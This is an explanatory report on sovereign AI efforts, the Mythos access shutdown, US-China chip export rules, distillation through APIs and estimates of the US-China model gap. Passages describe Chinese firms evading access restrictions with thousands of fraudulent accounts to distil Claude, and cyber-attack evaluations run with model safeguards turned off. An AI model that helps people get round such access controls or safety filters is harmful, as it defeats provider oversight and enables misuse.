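About half of the 116,000 training examples involved Welsh. About 37,500 came from professional translations of legislation and debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Another 20,000 were English conversations from Nvidia's training data, which Locai translated into Welsh with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Locai used a larger Qwen model to write 1,410 answers about British customs. Locai also included 30,000 examples of command-line work, picking those where Nemotron's next-word predictions were least certain.

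Most of the remaining examples were there to stop the model forgetting what it already knew. In Locai's trials on a 4-billion-parameter model, the added Welsh data raised the score on Welsh exam questions from 29% to 37.5%, but the score for following instructions fell from 84% to 77%. Locai therefore gave the full-size model more examples from Nemotron's own training and output.

The final run took nine hours and 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, or 74 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $150, excluding the trials, the data work and Drayson's time. The table gives scores in per cent. Both models had reasoning off for the Welsh tests and on for the others.

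| Test | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh science questions (50) | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Welsh exam questions (400) | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Command-line tasks (55) | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Following several instructions at once | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Harmful tasks completed (lower is better) | 55.4 | 53.8 |

The Welsh gains were nine more correct answers on one test and 21 more on the other. If the two models' answers are independent samples, the first gain is about 1.9 standard errors and the second about 1.5, so chance could account for part of each. The improvement is probably real, because both tests and the trials on the smaller model showed gains. But Drayson did not test a leading closed model in Welsh, and nobody had extensively reviewed the quality of Jupiter-N's Welsh.

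An adapted model also inherits its base's weaknesses. With reasoning turned off, Jupiter-N completed 73% of the harmful tasks, compared with 28% for L1-Large. Their unmodified bases, Nemotron and Qwen3, differed by almost as much. If Locai ran the two sets of tests in the same way, its switch to a more open base produced a model much less likely to refuse.

Jupiter-N is sovereign in the sense that a British organisation can keep the weights, run them on its own machines and change them without sending anyone its data. It would still work if Nvidia released no more models. But Locai trained it with Nvidia's software, on Nvidia's chips and largely on data from Nvidia or Nvidia's model, and a team does not learn how to build another Nemotron from 74 chip-hours of training. Jupiter-N is also a private product, although SecurityBrief UK reports that the British government's Incubator for AI is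 testing a Locai machine that runs models on site. Locai seems to accept the limits of adaptation, since it has signed an agreement with the cloud company Civo to train British models from scratch (see Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo sign deal*).

### The case for building, and the case against

The best argument for training models from scratch is that people learn to do it only by doing it. Lu and colleagues call the harm from postponing this "capability debt". A country that waits can buy better chips later, but will still lack engineers who have dealt with a failing training run. A domestic team may also help the country negotiate with foreign suppliers and give it something to fall back on if they withdraw. The team can also serve languages that commercial developers neglect.

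Against this, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while the value of a finished model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If so, the computing needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

or about a third after one year and an eighth after two. A government that simply wants a model of a certain quality has good reason to wait, or to take one that somebody else has released. It also has to persuade people to use its model. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the business market for model access.

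Singapore's SEA-LION team trained its first small models from scratch because it wanted the experience and because Meta's first LLaMA licence barred commercial use. Once better open models came with looser licences, the team adapted those instead of continuing to train its own. It went up to 70 billion parameters, then back down to 27 billion because users in the region could not afford to run the larger model. The early training presumably made the team better at adapting models, which suggests that a small, cheap project is enough to acquire many of the skills.

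The evidence on bargaining power is weaker. The United Arab Emirates has obtained a huge number of American chips, but it also had money and energy to offer, and it accepted limits on its cooperation with China. There is little sign that its Falcon models improved the terms.

Some British projects already duplicate each other's work. University College London, Nvidia and Bangor University have developed a separate Welsh model, also based on Nemotron, according to Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles*. A consortium of British companies is also building a national model. Duplication hardly matters at the price of Jupiter-N's training run, but it matters much more when each project trains from scratch.

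### Do national models win in their own languages?

National models sometimes beat global ones in local languages, but most of the comparisons come from the developers. Lu and colleagues, citing the developer of the Malaysian model ILMU, report that it beats global models on Malay tests. The Apertus team says its model leads in many individual languages. National models have the best chance of doing better in languages such as Khmer and Lao, where the leading companies have little commercial reason to improve their own models. Some of these languages lacked good tests, so the SEA-LION team had to write them.

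Irish is a less encouraging case for national developers. In *Qomhrá*, McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2025) compared how well six closed models wrote Irish and ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. They then used Gemini to produce training data for their own bilingual model, also called Qomhrá. It beat an earlier open Irish model by up to 29% on Irish tests, but some of its training data came from an American model that could already write Irish well.

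The most useful test covers a whole public service. Portugal's government portal has a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a rival chatbot that runs on local machines. It uses Gervásio, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model further trained in Portuguese, and retrieves passages from the same government website. They wrote 146 direct questions and a wordier version of each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 5 by how closely they matched the correct ones.

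| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |

The two chatbots were about equally good. But on direct questions, Portuguese training added 0.24 points to Llama's score, while retrieval added 0.61 to Gervásio's. Branco and colleagues did not test plain Llama with retrieval, so the Portuguese training may have contributed little to the final result. They also used the Llama model from which they had made Gervásio as the judge, which might have biased the scores in Gervásio's favour.

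The local system gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have handled, because it misclassified them as off topic. With ten Nvidia L40 chips it could serve 100 people at once, though some waited about half a minute for a short answer. A government agency could probably afford that hardware, which makes a good case for running an adapted model locally, but not for training one from scratch.

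### Mythos and the security argument

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking skills, to a few technology and security companies. European authorities could see almost nothing of it. Britain was already testing it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A month later the European Union still had no access, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Schaefer quoted Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, who said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

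At first Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, but the US government soon became involved. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations. On 2 June Anthropic nonetheless said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare (MLex, *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*, 2026).

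Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to Mythos or to Fable, its more widely used model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos on 26 June, and Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) described the order as Washington's first use of what some called a "kill switch".

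Woodward and Rogoyski argue from these events that attackers can download capable open models or misuse commercial accounts, while another government can cut defenders off from the best tools within days. They compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo because the United States, though an ally, might deny access to GPS in a crisis.

The comparison supports having an alternative, but a model doesn't stay useful for decades as a navigation system does. A domestic model would also have been a poor substitute for Mythos. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model in their cyber tests. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to break fully into a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tests of turning known flaws into working attacks, it never gained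 full control, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. South Korea has one of the best-funded model programmes and is still aiming to match the top Chinese open models, so a national model would probably have done worse than K3.

Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, does not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that governments store the weights of open models themselves, keep enough machines to run these models, and practise switching to them. The machines are expensive, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access. They think spending on basic security almost certainly protects a poorer country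 more than spending on training a model.

Britain's experience supports this advice. The country has no frontier laboratory of its own, but it got early access to Mythos through its AI Security Institute, which had the staff to test the model. Close relations with Washington surely helped too. Despite both advantages, British users lost access to Fable in June.

### What remains dependent, and who sells sovereignty

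Woodward and Rogoyski also list what national programmes still depend on.

| Country or group | Main approach | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | partnership with American companies | American chips and export conditions; limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | a state-backed company, Humain | American rules on technology |
| European Union | subsidised computing centres | imported chips, expensive energy |
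| India | models for use in public services | foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | selected domestic models and computing | global supply chains |
| Kenya | data centres run on geothermal power | foreign platforms and hardware |

Every country in the table depends on foreign suppliers for hardware, whether it builds, adapts or buys its model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's finding that about 70% of the national projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A domestic data centre full of American chips mostly moves the dependence from one American product to another. However, a country can lose access to an API overnight, whereas if it loses access to new chips it can keep using the ones it has for years.

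Suppliers have an interest in presenting such purchases as independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these suppliers with the foreign companies that ran Middle Eastern oil production in the twentieth century. Aramco, then American-owned, described itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation. Foreign oil companies trained local workers mostly to operate equipment and kept research and engineering abroad, so oil-producing countries still depended on foreign experts after nationalising their industries.

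Yew and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, but many of its courses and tools tie people to its own products. Its model-building software is open source, but a licence to use it in a working service starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services to Europeans as "sovereign" even though American law can still require the companies to hand over data, and a French minister has called this "sovereignty-washing".

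The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell a product. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' publicity, which is a better guide to how they describe their products than to how much control their customers lose. But the proposal to measure how much skill a deal transfers is a good one. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers partly on local training, research and wages. A government could similarly ask whether its engineers could retrain a model, or move it to another company's chips, after the supplier left.

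### Pooling the work

Countries that cannot afford all this alone could share it. In their AI guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, Singapore and Rwanda urge members to combine their demand and talent. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend shared regional computing centres and joint negotiations over access. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. The United Arab Emirates has financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips.

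SEA-LION is the best working example of countries building models together. Thailand and Indonesia helped collect data and train models, then adapted the results for local use. Each partner supplied knowledge the others lacked, and none had to pay for a frontier training run. An institute in one country can also build a model for another. Bulgaria's INSAIT made MamayLM, a Ukrainian model whose first version was based on Google's Gemma 2.

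Pooling is harder for frontier models. The partners would have to agree on where to put the machines, whose law applies and who gets priority in a crisis. A country that relies on a neighbour's computing centre still depends on a foreign supplier, though perhaps a friendlier one. Text collections, tests and finished weights are easier to share, because each partner can keep a full copy.

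## Disputes over chips and copied model outputs, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US government set limits on AI chip sales to most of the world, then abandoned them within four months. By the end of 2026 it had also stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, approved sales of a much stronger chip, and restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Meanwhile, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying American chips. The two governments also argued over distillation, which lets a developer with few chips benefit from computing that a competitor has already paid for.

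### The diffusion rule and the H20

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Biden left office. The rule divided countries into three tiers, which the law firm Perkins Coie described in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most of the rest could each buy chips with a combined score of up to 790 million through 2027 on BIS's measure of computing performance. That allowed each country roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which score about 15,800 apiece. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

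On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the quotas would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

By then the administration had already tightened its limits on chip sales to China. In April it told Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. The H20 has 15% of the arithmetic score of Nvidia's H200 but 83% of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed itself three months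 later. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip could track its users or be shut off remotely. Nvidia denied that it could do either. Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, and in September they reportedly told them to stop buying another Nvidia product made for China. Officials cited security, but fewer Nvidia imports also meant more customers for Huawei.

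### The H200, approved in Washington and held up in Beijing

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's arithmetic score is the same as the H100's and almost seven times the H20's. A rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption that such sales would be denied with case-by-case review, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule covered chips with scores below 21,000, which included the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000.

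Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it had shipped to users in the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which also had to pass through the country so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

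Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a BIS statement. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China would probably overtake the United States in AI (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026)).

Few chips arrived at first. Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). In July, Kessler still described actual exports as trivial (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to a Financial Times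 report relayed by Moon (*China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, 2026). Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case and made companies keep most of their American-approved allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Both governments' approvals must therefore be counted separately from deliveries. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That figure is correct for approvals, since the listed companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD had licences for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips approved, but most of those chips had probably not arrived.

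On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. The Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that stock would be worth $18 billion, far more than the reported sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

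### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

A Chinese company could also own or rent American chips in another country. Under the 2023 rules, its foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy them. When Washington dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, some in the trade apparently came to doubt that this requirement still applied, and investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) calls the result an accidental loophole. A year later, BIS said the requirement had applied all along (Quartz, 2026). Its legal argument is good, because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and did not depend on it (CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

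Chinese customers could legally rent computing power abroad. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides it to them from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of ties to one of Megaspeed's former leaders. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

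Days after the resignation, BIS (2026) announced a rule against using remote access to get around the chip controls. It took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

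The limit is 12 million points for a single data centre or a group of linked ones, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic score, so on 760 chips the run would last

2,788,000 / 760 ≈ 3,670 hours

or about five months. A Chinese company could still repeat the training of a good model from 2024, then, but it could not train a frontier model of 2026 in a reasonable time. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

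The day after the rule took effect, Trump said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", but gave no details. Taken literally, that policy would end projects his administration has promoted, such as Stargate UAE.

### How much computing power China has

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The scores below are calculated from published speeds or analysts' estimates, and the figures for the Ascend 950PR are those Huawei announced in September 2025.

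| Chip | Maker | Arithmetic score | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | about 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| H200 | Nvidia | about 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Nvidia | about 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 |

The 910C has about a third of the B200's score. Huawei makes up for this by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, but uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption may be acceptable.

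Making enough of the chips is harder. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Those chips would have a combined score of 7.5 billion, compared with at least 13.9 billion for the 879,000 American chips that Washington approved. Both totals are based on plans or licences, so they measure potential supply, not what Chinese companies received.

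Past output also overstates what Chinese factories can do alone. CSIS estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries, enough for about a million 910C chips, which contain two dies each.

Memory may be the tighter limit on Huawei's output. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Chinese company CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. To make more, Huawei would need its stockpile of foreign memory, its own new production or smuggled supplies.

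CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban.

Chinese companies can train large models on domestic chips. In April 2025 Huawei's researchers described Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters that they had trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend processors. By the rule of six, that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. But Huawei's engineers know their own chips better than anyone, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips to train V4. It uses Ascend chips to run V4 for customers, which is easier because a fault interrupts a few answers instead of a training run that lasts weeks.

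### How distillation through an API works

To distil a closed model, a developer sends thousands of prompts to the model's API and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, often with help from another model, and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest. This is ordinary training on machine-generated text. A company distilling its own model can do better, because it sees the probability that the stronger model gave to every possible token. An API usually returns only the chosen tokens, and the leading companies hide much of their models' reasoning.

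Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can be useful with only a few thousand examples. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages. The case appears in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents carried by AsiaOne. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could get repeated use from one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

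Distillation works well for skills that examples can demonstrate, such as laying out a proof or using a programming tool. It cannot transfer much that the prompts don't cover, and the student model still needs expensive training of its own before it can learn from the answers.

A model trained on a stronger model's answers should also fail where the stronger model refuses to answer. Kimi K3 may be an example. On the 41 hacking tests in ExploitBench, K3 never gained full control and averaged 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, a much wider gap than on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot put less work into hacking than into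 programming. To distinguish between the two, testers would need to compare K3 with Chinese models whose developers had not used Claude, on several subjects that Claude's filters block and several that they don't.

### The accusations and the Chinese defence

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had separately accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

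Anthropic had given the most detailed evidence in February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, partly by matching internet addresses and other account data. OpenAI told Congress the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

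DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, but even that share could be harmful. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to teach its R1 reasoning model and the smaller models derived from it, so its 150,000 exchanges with Anthropic's models would be a significant addition if they were all useful.

Account records can show who queried a model, unless a reseller hides the customer's identity, but not what the company did with the answers. A developer may query a competitor's model to compare it with its own, as Tsinghua's researchers did with GPT-3. A model that writes like Claude, or even says it is Claude, may have learned to do so from the web, where chatbot output is now common. DeepSeek's researchers gave this explanation in 2025, writing that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that they had not deliberately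 added such answers in the last stage of that training. Outsiders would need the training data to check, and almost no company, Chinese or American, publishes it.

Chinese researchers do distil American models, and some have published papers about it. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers have done it too (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The dispute is about the use of false accounts and how much of the best Chinese models' ability comes from copied answers.

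American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and said that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports. Distillation is a standard technique, and OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper recommended it, but that does not resolve the complaint about access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competing ones, though breaking those terms is not in itself a crime.

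A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have an interest in the explanation they gave. The second account fits the published record better, because DeepSeek's papers describe savings in training and memory that copying text would not provide. But those papers are mostly about efficiency, and distillation would help more with the last stages of training, which turn a competent model into a good assistant or programmer.

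### Do the controls work?

The chairmen of two House committees said in April 2026 that chip controls had "strengthened America's advantage", and that China was getting round them through smuggling, distillation and remote access (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026)). Defenders of the controls point out that Chinese developers complain of shortages. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans, not money, were the company's problem. DeepSeek and Moonshot ran short of capacity after their 2026 releases. The request for 3.4 million chips is probably better evidence, even if some buyers asked for more than they needed, because it shows what Chinese companies wanted when they could already buy from Huawei.

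Critics of the export controls argue that the shortage of chips led Chinese engineers to train models more efficiently, and they usually cite DeepSeek-V3. But better methods spread to other companies, especially when their inventors publish them. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both learn to train twice as efficiently, the American company can still do ten times as much training. Efficiency offsets the controls only to the extent that Chinese companies improve faster than American ones, or that extra computing has become less useful.

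Huang objected on commercial and strategic grounds, saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, every sale Nvidia loses funds Huawei's next chip and brings more programmers to Huawei's software. The argument serves Nvidia's interests. It may still be right about the years before 2025, but it has become weaker since. When Washington did allow sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing held back purchases, so American sales could not have kept China dependent for long unless Beijing agreed to it.

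Beijing's import limits also complicate the defenders' case. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, part of China's current chip shortage is its own government's choice. The government may think a stronger chip industry is worth a few years of slower progress, which would suggest that it expects the controls to last.

Reliable information about what hardware trained the best Chinese models could help settle the argument. If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s, its success shows that the controls leak, but is little evidence of whether Chinese companies can manage without American chips. If it used older or Chinese chips, the critics have a much better case. The new limit on rented computing will provide another test from February 2027. If BIS enforces the rule and the rented chips mattered, companies that rent heavily in Southeast Asia should fall behind other Chinese companies over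 the following year. An accurate count of Huawei's production, if anyone could make one, would also help, particularly a count of the chips it makes with Chinese-made dies and memory.

The American companies could roughly test how much distillation helps Chinese developers by shutting down suspect accounts in stages. If copied answers are the main source of Chinese progress, new Chinese models should soon improve more slowly in the subjects where access was cut, while American models keep improving. The companies have the records needed to check this, but so far they have published counts of accounts and messages, which cannot show how much the copying helped.

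## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and called it "effectively closed". That spring the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

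These estimates disagree mostly because they rely on different tests. The rules for turning scores into a gap account for some of the rest.

### What 2.7% means

Stanford's figure comes from people's votes between models on Chatbot Arena. The top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. The ratings work like those of chess players, in that the difference between two of them predicts how often one model will beat the other:

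chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

Here d is the leader's advantage in points. With d = 39, people should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, excluding ties.

Expressing the lead as a percentage means very little, because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. The American model's 39-point lead is 2.7% of 1,464. It would be 1.6% if the site added 1,000 points to every rating and 8.4% if the site subtracted 1,000, but the American model would still win 56% of the time in both cases.

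A 56% win rate is a small advantage, and most people chatting with the two models would probably notice little difference. But it is a poor guide to how the models compare on harder work, since few visitors will check a long proof or program before they vote.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A test marked out of 100 has a real zero, but percentage gaps shrink as the test becomes easy for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 96% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 90%, a gap of about 6%, but DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes.

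### Many tests on one scale

A test stops being useful for comparisons once the best models get nearly everything right, so anyone tracking progress over several years has to join old tests to new ones. Epoch does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the version Epoch uses, which amounts to

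expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the ability needed to score 50% on the test. The slope, a, is larger for tests that separate models of similar ability more sharply. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

CAISI applies a simpler version to individual tasks, with the same slope for each. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

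Both methods reduce a model's performance to one number. That works well if models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was far behind it in hacking, so its overall score depends a good deal on how much weight each subject gets.

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index by hand. In July scaling01 objected that 58% of the weight went to agent tasks and short programming problems, and thought the index measured everyday usefulness better than general ability. This seems fair, though most customers want to know about everyday usefulness.

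SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* instead compares models within eras, scoring each one relative to the best result on that era's tests. By this measure, the open model DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI was already moving into the next era with its o1 reasoning models.

### Turning scores into months

Most estimates of the capability gap measure how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch repeats this comparison for every day and averages the results, treating scores within one point as equal. The largest gap it found, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

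An average over every day will be larger than a figure taken on release days, because the gap grows by a day each day until the next Chinese model comes out. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The gap at release would have been 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot started selling access.

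The choice of test makes a bigger difference. The table shows estimates of how far each of three models trailed the best American or closed models available to the public.

| Model | Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
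| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days, rising to 93 by 3 December |

The 2.2-month figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and scaling01 made the first and third estimates for Kimi K3. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to track models over time on one continuous scale.

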